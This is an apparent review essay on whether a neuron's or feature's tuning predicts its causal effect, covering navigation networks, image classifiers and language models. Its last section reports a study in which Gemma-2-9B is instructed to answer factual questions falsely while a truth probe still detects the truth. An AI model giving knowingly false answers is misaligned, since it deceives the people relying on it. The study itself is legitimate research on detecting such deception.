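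They also cite evidence from animals. Some entorhinal cells respond to a combination of grid position and heading. In the standard model of the circuit, a grid cell excites such cells that share its lattice, and they excite the grid cell whose lattice is shifted in the direction of movement. Connections estimated from spike timing match this pattern. In another experiment, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

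The journal eLife, which published the review, cautions that the evidence for the path-integration account is not yet as definitive as the review sometimes suggests. The receptor experiment most closely matches the pruning experiments, but a genetic change to a whole region may have effects that nobody measured.

Dorrell and Whittington accept that standard recurrent networks can path-integrate without their grid units. They favour an explanation in which such networks split the two-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones, each of which band-like units can solve. The network then builds grid units from the bands, because the place-cell pattern it has to output rewards a particular spatial frequency. The formula that Schøyen and colleagues use for an ideal grid cell shows how bands can do this:

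activity = max(0, cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x))

Each cosine is a set of stripes with direction and spacing given by k. The three directions are 60° apart, so the sum peaks on a hexagonal lattice of points where all three sets of stripes cross. Units with this hexagonal pattern could depend on the bands without contributing to the integration.

The ablations test whether particular artificial networks use grid cells for path integration, not whether the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington think the brain and these networks use fundamentally different mechanisms, for reasons nobody yet understands. But the ablations do undermine one argument that the brain uses grid cells this way, which is that networks trained to path-integrate develop similar units and must therefore need them for the task. A close match to recordings doesn't settle the matter either, since Zhang's "twin" networks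 reproduced the original's activity but reacted differently to perturbation.

### Steering an agent along a track

Hawes and Nolan studied a simpler form of path integration, in which they could trace how single neurons affected the agent's behavior. Their agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward by stopping between 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward by a random amount. The network receives the agent's speed, a signal that marks the two ends of the track and a signal that confirms a reward. On half of the training trials, a cue also switches on inside the reward zone. On the rest, called "uncued" trials, the agent has to work out its location from its speed.

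When Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds, the agent still stopped in the right place, so it had learned to track distance rather than count steps. They concentrated on one agent with 512 recurrent neurons and checked the main results in other networks with different sizes, designs and random seeds.

A few principal components summarised this network's activity well, as in many trained networks. The first two together traced a loop that followed the agent's location. Most neurons contributed to several components, and those that contributed most to the first two typically ramped up or down as the agent approached the reward zone.

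Hawes and Nolan tested what the components do by clamping them. This works like patching along a direction in activation space, except that they chose the new value along the component instead of taking it from another input. They clamped the components at every step, and the altered activity fed both the output layers and the next recurrent step, so they measured a total effect.

Clamping the first two components changed where the agent stopped. When the researchers held them at values that normally occur far from the reward zone, the agent did not stop anywhere on the track. When they held them at values from the reward zone or just before it, the agent stopped all along the track. On cued trials, the agent could in principle have ignored its own location estimate, but it stopped for the cue only if the clamped values corresponded to a place near the reward zone. This is strong evidence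 that the two components carry the location estimate that the agent acts on, because setting them to the values for another location made the agent behave as if it were there.

How much variance a component explained was a poor guide to its importance. Component 6 explained only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it to zero lowered performance on uncued trials by 93%. A decoder could still read the agent's location almost as well as before, so clamping evidently disrupted some other part of the computation. Component 3, which carried information about speed, seemed to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training.

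A clamp might do harm just by pushing the network into an abnormal state. Hawes and Nolan checked this for component 6 and found that each neuron stayed within its normal range and overall activity stayed on its usual path. When they instead multiplied all the recurrent weights by 1.1, activity moved far from that path and the agent earned only 12.8% of the reward.

### Neurons with similar tuning and different effects

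If the first two components hold the location estimate, one might expect the neurons with the largest loadings on them to have the most influence on where the agent stops. Hawes and Nolan tested this with a displacement score for each neuron. They ran the network through the track at a constant speed of 1, with the inputs fixed in advance, and zeroed what the neuron sent to other recurrent neurons. They then measured how far this moved the place where the agent was most likely to stop:

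displacement = peak of stop probability with the neuron zeroed − peak in the normal run

The neuron's own connections to the output layers stayed intact, so the score measures only its indirect effect, through the rest of the network. Because the inputs were fixed, the score also excludes effects that come from changes in the agent's movements.

Neither a neuron's loading on the second component nor the correlation between its activity and location reliably identified the neurons with large displacement scores. The score was much better at finding small groups that could move the stopping place. The researchers could shift the stopping place predictably by manipulating fewer than 2% of the neurons, chosen for their effect on behaviour. In one version, they scaled the output of eight neurons (1.6% of the network) up or down instead of removing it. They needed larger groups when they chose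 neurons by loading alone.

This comparison alone is partly circular because Hawes and Nolan chose the neurons for a similar effect. The group experiments add evidence because they also altered the neurons' direct effect on the output, and because the effects of single neurons could have cancelled out when combined.

The researchers avoided much of the circularity by comparing neurons with similar tuning. They took the 16 neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with location, divided them into the eight with higher and the eight with lower displacement scores, and zeroed each half. They did the same with the ten neurons that had the largest loadings on the second component, in two groups of five. Neurons with similar tuning or similar loadings differed markedly in their effect on behaviour.

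The researchers tested whether tuning is enough to predict a neuron's effect. If it were, the damage would be similar for the two halves, since both consist of neurons near the top of the same tuning list. The displacement score is used only to divide the list. Chance variation in that score is unlikely to explain the difference, because the network and its inputs were fixed when the researchers measured the score. The halves may still differ in properties other than how closely their neurons track location, such as average activity or the strength of outgoing connections, and these might well explain why one half matters more.

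The result is consistent with Dinc and colleagues' memory networks, where a unit's tuning and its effect depend on different weights. Hawes and Nolan's agent is a harder test, because the mismatch between tuning and effect arose through ordinary reinforcement learning rather than by design.

### Weak connections that correct the location estimate

The leading components also leave out part of how the agent stays accurate. Hawes and Nolan split the matrix of recurrent weights W into 512 simple patterns, or modes:

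W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₅₁₂u₅₁₂v₅₁₂ᵀ

Each mode measures how far the activity lies along the pattern v, multiplies the result by the strength σ and adds that much of the pattern u to the next step's input. A matrix's rank is the number of modes it needs. The first two modes were on average about five times as strong as the others, and their output patterns closely matched the first two principal components. This suggests but does not establish that those two modes are the mechanism and the other 510 are leftovers from training.

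At the speeds used in training, a network rebuilt from only the five strongest modes earned more than 75% of the reward, and on uncued trials its first stops fell in the reward zone. But networks needed at least 224 modes to earn more than 99%. At half the usual speed, even a network with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials.

To find out what the weaker modes contribute, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and then changed the speed for a single step. The location estimate in the first two modes immediately overshot slightly at some points on the track and undershot slightly at others. In the full network, the estimate returned to its proper value at the next step. When they removed all but the first two modes just before that step, the estimate did not recover. Keeping the first four modes left a smaller error, but matching the full network required more than 224 modes.

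Small errors matter because path integration adds them up. If an estimate rises 10% too slowly, it will reach 100 only when the agent is at 111, six units beyond the reward zone.

The researchers then cut connections between particular modes, with the agent moving at half the usual speed. Removing the first or second mode's connection to itself reduced the uncued reward to zero, as expected if these modes store the location. Removing their inputs from the weaker modes also quickly reduced the reward to zero, although each of those inputs was small. Removing the inputs to the weaker modes had little effect.

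The same neurons take part in both the strong and weak modes, so a neuron's loading on the first two components describes its role in estimating location but not in correcting that estimate. Some of its influence may come from these corrections, but the experiments don't show how much of the variation in displacement scores this explains.

The experiments also don't show that path integration requires so many modes, because they removed modes from a network that had learned to use all of them. A network that had only five from the start might have found a different solution. The pattern recurred in a second task, in which an agent had to find a reward in a two-dimensional maze. A network with 64 modes obtained as much reward as the full network, but it navigated less efficiently and its activity indicated the agent's location less accurately. After a change of speed, the errors in the first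 mode were below 0.2 in the full network but rose above 1.0 when only two modes remained.

### Units that favour directions or landmarks

Tuning and causal effect agreed better in a study that chose units by their relation to the network's output. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 20 LSTM agents to find a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Each square contained a different object. The layout changed on every trial, and the agent knew only roughly where the goal and some landmarks were. At each step it could either choose a direction, such as up or left, or name a neighbouring object to move to. Both kinds of choice led to the same squares, but choosing a direction depends on where the goal lies, while naming an object depends on recognising what is nearby.

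The agents mostly chose directions, but switched to objects when next to a landmark or the goal. Human volunteers did much the same.

Lan and colleagues then looked for the units behind each strategy by measuring how well each unit's activity explained the network's scores for the direction choices and for the object choices. They labeled the ten units that best explained the direction scores "vector" units and the ten that best explained the object scores "transition" units. Ten units that explained little of either served as a control.

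The researchers lesioned each group and tested the agents on two versions of the task, one allowing only directions and the other only objects. Lesioning the vector units did more harm in the directions-only version than lesioning the transition units did, and the reverse was true in the objects-only version. This is a double dissociation, so the result doesn't just reflect one version being more fragile. When the agents could choose freely, they chose directions less often after losing the vector units and objects less often after losing the transition units.

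The control units were a weak comparison because the researchers had picked them for having almost no relation to the output. Comparing the vector units with the transition units is more convincing because they selected both with the same procedure.

Each group was also better at encoding the variables its strategy needs. Vector units were more likely to respond to the same region of the grid in every layout, and a decoder could read the locations of the agent and the goal from them more accurately. Transition units more accurately indicated whether a landmark or the goal was next to the agent. The agents showed no strong evidence of grid cells, which many theories assign a role in navigating by direction.

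Unlike unit A in the toy network, the chosen units affected the output that their activity predicted. Lan and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of output probably helped, because a unit that merely reflected the network's overall activity would have been related to both.

### The virtual rodent

The effect of a tuned unit may also depend on where it sits in the network. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained networks to move a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. A single network had to run along a corridor with gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of a bowl-shaped landscape and tap a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart.

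The network had two recurrent parts, a core and a set of policy layers. The core combined what the rat saw with signals from its body, and learned to predict future reward. The policy layers received the core's output and some of the sensory signals, and produced the movements. Activity in the core changed over seconds and differed greatly between tasks, while activity in the policy layers changed faster and was more similar across tasks when the rat made the same movement.

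The researchers tested perturbations on two movements that the rat regularly used to reach the ball, a rear and a spinning jump. They ranked neurons by how strongly their activity changed during each movement, then clamped groups of neurons to their mean values. Clamping 64 of the 128 neurons in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. Clamping core neurons that were also active during the jump did not prevent it, but the rat sometimes missed the ball.

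Neurons in both the policy layer and the core would have ranked near the top by activity during the jump. The policy-layer neurons helped produce the movement, while the core neurons apparently helped aim it. Measuring only whether the rat still jumped would have made the core neurons appear to do nothing.

The evidence is less precise than in the other studies because it comes from two trained networks and mainly compares layers. It therefore doesn't establish that the neurons most active during a jump mattered more than other neurons in the same layer.

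Merel and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, overwriting neurons with their average activity during a natural movement. This sometimes made the rat spin in the middle of the tapping task. It worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Activating the core rarely produced a spin and instead produced sporadic dashes, like those the rat made when searching the maze. Success also depended on the rat's posture and on what it was already doing.

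## Image classifiers

In 2018, two groups removed single units from image classifiers and measured the damage to performance. Morcos and colleagues averaged the damage over all classes and found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues also measured the damage for each class separately, and found that removing a selective unit could badly impair recognition of particular classes. The two findings are compatible, despite seeming opposed, because they rest on different measures of damage.

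### Damage averaged over all classes

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks: one with two hidden layers for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for sorting small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a filter that applies the same weights at every position in the image. The researchers calculated each unit's class selectivity index, then set the unit's output to zero and measured how much the network's prediction error rose on new images.

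In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it, and many highly selective units had minimal impact when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective filter tended to do less damage. In ResNet-50, removing selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Pooling the layers may account for part of the negative correlation. Selectivity rose with depth, while removing units did more damage in early layers, so a pooled correlation could be negative even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also looked at each layer separately. The early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

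The same paper links reliance on single units to memorisation. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could learn those images only by memorising them. When they removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy on their training images sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design trained on true labels, the five most accurate on new images tolerated removals better than the five least accurate. In another set of 192 networks, also trained on true labels, tolerance of removals had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

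Batch normalisation, which lowers class selectivity, also made networks more tolerant of having units removed. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggest that highly selective units may be harmful. But batch normalisation changes many other things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selectivity.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing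 the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Averaging explains the contrast, since a loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Averaging can also reverse the ranking of units by importance. If removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points, and removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point, the overall losses are 0.14 points and 1 point, so the unselective unit looks about seven times as important. Selectivity can therefore correlate negatively with overall damage even in a network where every selective unit improves accuracy on its own class.

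Gains on other classes can also hide the damage from deleting a unit. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that deleting selective units from a late layer of AlexNet lowered performance on the matching category but improved it on the others. Deleting some of these units improved performance overall.

Averaging across classes can't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, though. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a loss of 50 percentage points on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to detect.

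### How well selectivity predicts class damage

Zhou and colleagues call class selectivity a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, however, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) describe the correlation between selectivity and the loss on the worst-hit class as relatively weak, at about 0.22 in magnitude, and note that many highly selective units were unimportant. Barrett and Morcos had also worked on the study that Zhou and colleagues were answering, but the number supports Barrett and colleagues' reading, since a rank correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the ranks.

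Selectivity did better at predicting which class would lose the most accuracy without a given unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using units from three networks, and tested it on units from two others. It was right for 38% of the units, compared with 0.3% for random guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether this specialisation is particular to units, or whether removing any direction in a layer's activity would damage some class as much. When they removed random directions from the same layer, the worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit.

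A class may also depend on several units together. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) ranks the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained on Places, by how much removing each one reduces recognition of a given class. It ranks the units on training images and tests groups of them on new images, so the units are not tested on the same images used to choose them. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column is accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

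| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, and without them the network's accuracy on that class was little better than chance. The pattern was similar for other classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%.

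The four units most important for classifying ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These appear in many scenes, so a unit can be sharply tuned to snow and still have a modest class selectivity index. Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tended to match recognisable concepts better than units important to one class or none. Measuring tuning to classes rather than concepts may therefore partly explain why class selectivity is only weakly related to importance.

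Bau and colleagues chose their groups of units by causal effect, so their experiment doesn't show that tuning alone can identify the important units. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* comes closer to testing this. The network in that study learned to tell views of different images apart without category labels. The researchers zeroed groups of units selective for categories such as faces or scenes and then tested object recognition. Zeroing different groups produced distinct and predictable deficits.

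### Training networks to be more or less selective

All of these experiments removed units from a trained network, after the other units had learned their weights with the removed units present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, object that such experiments can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They add that redundancy can hide a property's importance, and cite work by Amjad and colleagues. That work also found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it when units were removed one at a time, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

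Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = cross-entropy − α·S

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. S is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The output layer is excluded because it has to be selective. The researchers trained 20 networks at each value of α.

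With α at 0, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Setting α to −1 reduced selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from its value at α = 0. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. Even the smallest positive α lowered accuracy significantly, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

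Reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy in two other networks, but it did little harm. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. A version of VGG16 lost about 1 point when its selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

A network can distinguish classes with less selective units. For example, eight units that each respond to a different one of eight classes have a selectivity index of 1. Three units can identify the same eight classes if each class has its own three-digit binary code and each unit represents one digit. Each unit is then active for half of the classes and has an index of 0.4.

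Penalizing selectivity in single units might just move it to directions that combine them. A network could also lower its selectivity index without losing any information by adding a constant to every unit's activity. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most class-selective directions and subtracted each direction's minimum activity before scoring it. In all but the last two convolutional layers, stronger penalties also reduced selectivity along these directions, so it had not merely moved there from single units. In the last two, it stayed much the same, so those layers apparently still separated the classes, but less along individual units.

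These results show that networks can learn the tasks with far less class selectivity in single units than they normally develop. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units. Unit B is essential in the toy network, for example, even though one could train another network to spread the same signal over ten units. The harm from a positive α also doesn't show that naturally selective units are harmful, because the extra term may force units to give up features that several classes share.

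### Why a probe can succeed where ablation does little

Linear probes often decode an image's class well from selective units whose removal has little effect. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, investigated this mismatch in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For each class they tested, they gave every unit two scores:

selectivity = mean activity for the class − mean activity for other classes

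magnitude = mean activity over all images

In one study, researchers divided the units in each layer into four bands by selectivity and each band into four groups by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size. They trained a probe on each group. Separately, they zeroed the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

Probes worked best on groups of units that strongly preferred either the class or other classes. Zeroing the units that preferred other classes had no effect on recognition of the class. Removing most groups of units that preferred the class did little damage, but removing the group that was both most selective and most active did by far the most. In one layer of AlexNet, removing this group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by almost 300 places, whereas "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer. Removing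 the most selective and most active group also did the most damage in the other three networks, although other groups mattered too in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes are somewhat useful because the units they pick out partly overlap with the units the network relies on. The ablation method may explain some of the mismatch. A unit that is active for everything except juncos is informative about juncos, but it is already inactive on images of them, so zeroing it does not affect the network's response to them. Testing whether this inactivity matters would require raising the unit's activity on junco images to the level it has on other images.

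Zeroing a unit removes its average activity as well as its variation, so some of the damage from zeroing highly active groups may come from losing that average. High activity alone is not enough to cause much damage, however, because zeroing active but unselective groups had little effect in AlexNet and VGG16. Mean ablation, which preserves the average, would show how much of the damage comes from losing it.

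A unit's effect on the output also depends on its weights to later layers. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated each filter's contribution to the output of a ResNet-50 from the filter's activity and the gradient of the output. They grouped filters that tended to contribute together, then removed the leading filters from the groups most closely associated with a class. They needed to remove fewer filters to abolish recognition of the class than when they formed the groups from activity alone. This is partly expected, because the contribution score already estimates a filter's effect on the output. Unlike activity, the contribution score also shows that some highly active filters lower the network's score for the class it predicts.

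### Selective units early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's main blocks of layers during the first epoch. In the first three blocks it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in the last block it stayed high.

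The researchers then removed units from networks saved at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In the first and third blocks, this did more damage early in training than later, whereas removing units in random order did about the same damage throughout. The trend was less clear in the second block.

Selective units were still not the most important ones in the first three blocks, where removing random units did more damage at every stage of training. In the last block, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. However, Ranadive and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, which could hardly have fallen after the removal of a unit that served just one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

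To test whether the early peak is useful, they applied the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three blocks with α set to −20. Networks penalised from the start never reached normal accuracy while the penalty remained. When the penalty began after any one of the first five epochs, networks did almost as well as those without it. Encouraging more selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

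Ranadive and colleagues suspect selective units begin as crude shortcuts. Early in training, activity in the first and last blocks is very similar, which suggests the network is close to linear and later layers can reuse class signals from earlier ones. On this view, the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are mostly left over from early training.

The timing experiment supports part of this account. A strong penalty is harmful at the very start of training, although a penalty of α = −1 from the start made little difference. But a strong penalty might disrupt the first steps of learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. An equally disruptive penalty on some other property of the units would be a useful control. A network penalised from epoch 5 also has 85 epochs left to learn other ways to do what its selective units did, so its good final accuracy doesn't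 show that those units were contributing nothing when the penalty began.

### Regions of varied and uniform tuning

How much a tuned unit matters may also depend on the tuning of its neighbours. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose units sit on a two-dimensional sheet, as neurons do in the visual cortex. Each unit learns its own weights, and an extra term in the loss penalises differences between neighbours' weights. The task was to sort photographs into 565 categories.

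Units in the first layer came to prefer lines at particular angles. In some regions of the sheet, neighbouring units preferred much the same angle, and in others their preferences varied. Lu and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the preferred angles in a small window:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of units in the window that prefer a given one of the eight angles. H is 0 if all the units prefer the same angle and ln 8 ≈ 2.08 if their preferences are evenly spread. Each unit may still be sharply tuned when H is high, because H measures how preferences vary across the window.

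Lu and colleagues then removed either the quarter of units in the most uniform regions or the quarter in the most varied ones. The table shows the networks' accuracy.

| Strength of the smoothness term | Intact | Uniform regions removed | Varied regions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.0% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 21.1% |
| 10 | 35.9% | 29.1% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 10.1% |

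In the networks with a smoothness term, removing the varied regions did much more harm than removing the uniform ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to units in uniform regions largely duplicating one another, which makes their loss less damaging. Without the smoothness term, variety was almost constant across the sheet, and removing the slightly more uniform regions did more harm.

Redundancy is probably not the only reason that removing varied regions reduces accuracy more than removing uniform ones. Each unit receives input from only a small part of the image, and the varied regions formed where the images contained the most useful information, usually the centre. Removing these regions therefore also removed some of the network's information about the objects it had to recognise. When the researchers trained a network on photographs shifted towards one corner, the varied region moved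 with them. Removing it reduced accuracy from 25% to 3.5%, while removing uniform regions reduced it only to 22.1%. This rules out position on the sheet as the explanation, but the varied region still coincided with the most useful part of the image. An experiment could separate the two effects by removing equal numbers of units that receive input from the same part of the image, and comparing units that have close duplicates among the remaining units with units that do not.

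## Language models

Most current language models are transformers, which have no recurrent units. A unit can affect the prediction of the next word directly, through what it adds to the residual stream (the vector that each layer updates in turn), or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

### The best ranking for a probe

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking the neurons of M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. They defined a neuron as one of the 768 numbers that represent a word after a given layer. They ranked the neurons after layers 2, 7 and 12 for nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense or gender. Not every language has every attribute, and the study covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

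The first ranking ("Linear") used the weights of a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. The second ("Gaussian") used a probe that assumes that each neuron's activity follows a bell curve, and repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the probe's predictions. The third ("Probeless") used no probe and gave each neuron the score

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the neuron's mean activity on words with value z of the attribute, and the sum runs over pairs of values.

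Earlier studies had judged a ranking of neurons by how well the probe that produced it performed using only the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov showed that this confuses a good ranking with a good probe. In some combinations, the Gaussian probe did better with its ranking reversed than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. In others, the Gaussian probe did so poorly that the linear probe beat it even with randomly chosen neurons. When they gave the same probe different rankings, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

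The order changed when the researchers altered the neurons inside the model and looked at the words it then predicted in English, Spanish and French. A change counted as successful only if it altered the attribute and nothing else. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" counted, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" did not.

Zeroing neurons was of little use. In most combinations, the researchers could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation. So they instead pushed the top neurons towards their average for a different value of the attribute:

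new activity = h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

The multiplier α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Pushing 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 produced the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same neurons never had this effect.

The table shows results for layer 12. Each cell gives the share of predictions that had the right word but the wrong value, and the number of neurons beyond which pushing more brought little further gain.

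| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 neurons | 16%, 140 neurons | 40%, 80 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |

Across M-BERT as a whole, Probeless usually produced the most changes of the intended kind, and did so with the fewest neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

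However, the comparison favours Probeless, because Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their two means and the push moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. For the same α, a neuron whose means differ by 2 moves four times as far as one whose means differ by 0.5. Probeless may therefore have done better partly because its top-ranked neurons received the biggest pushes. Comparing the rankings at an equal total push would be fairer. The Linear ranking tended to overlap more with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking did, so it may have shared some of this advantage.

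The pushes were also very large. With α at 8, the top neuron moves by eight times the normal difference between, for example, masculine and feminine words. Smaller pushes produced fewer of the intended changes. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons can control the attribute, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them.

### Input features and output features

Sparse autoencoders have given researchers many more units to choose from, and people who want to steer a model have often chosen features by the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this is the wrong criterion. They took features from two versions of Google's Gemma 2, used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens each feature most promotes, and gave each feature two scores based on its list.

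The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also on the list:

input score = (activating tokens on the list) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how the prediction changed:

output score = P(amplified) − P(normal), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here V is the vocabulary size, and p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked listed token. For a token near the top, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

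One feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It was active on the word "primary" and, according to the logit lens, promoted the same word. But when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. It promoted "hair", and amplifying it moderately led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

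Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in between scored low on both.

The input score measures whether a feature promotes the tokens it responds to, so a feature can respond to a single topic and still score 0 if it promotes different words. The neuron that promotes "John" for questions about password-cracking software would be an example. Few features score high on both scores, which is unsurprising because predicting the next token seldom requires repeating the current one, and is not quite a conflict between selectivity and causal effect.

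The output score is still useful for choosing features. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. But this count uses the same 20 tokens as the output score. A feature that makes one of these tokens likely after a neutral prompt will probably make them likely in other short texts too.

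AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, provides a more independent test because it doesn't use that token list. On the larger model, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (a factor of 1.2). The two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper's summary is relative to the lower scores that AxBench's creators had reported for autoencoder features. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at about 1.07. The filter can't help with a concept whose features all have low output scores.

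Choosing features by their activity can also work. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four ways of ranking features by activity, including the difference in mean activity between desired and undesired texts. On Llama-2-7B, steering with the features ranked highest by this difference raised the success rate from 38.2% to 59.7% for sentiment and from 62.8% to 80.8% for avoiding toxic text.

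The exact order of the features mattered less. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features from a ranking and drew another 50 at random from about the next hundred. Some of the 32 sets they made this way steered better than the top 100. A few could have done so by chance, but that would be less likely if features ranked 51 to 100 were clearly better than those ranked 101 to 150. The researchers then favoured features that point in a similar direction to highly ranked ones, even if their own scores were lower. This improved results for all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking, though never by more than 4.5 percentage points.

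### Features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues chose features by their relation to a truth probe rather than by their activity. They applied the probe to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer falsely when judging factual statements. The probe still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

A feature with activity f adds f·d to the model's running list, where d is the feature's direction. Their two rankings of 16,384 features came from these scores:

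probe alignment = |w · d|

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f|

Here w is the probe's direction and M is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. The rank correlation over all features was only 0.10.

Neither score depends directly on how active a feature is. By the chain rule, ∂M/∂f = g · d, where g is the gradient of M with respect to the running list and d is the feature's direction. Both scores therefore compare d with another direction, one with w and the other with g. A feature that is inactive on every test statement could rank first on both scores, although ablating it would do nothing. The low correlation mainly reflects the difference between w and g, and is weaker evidence about which features carry the signal.

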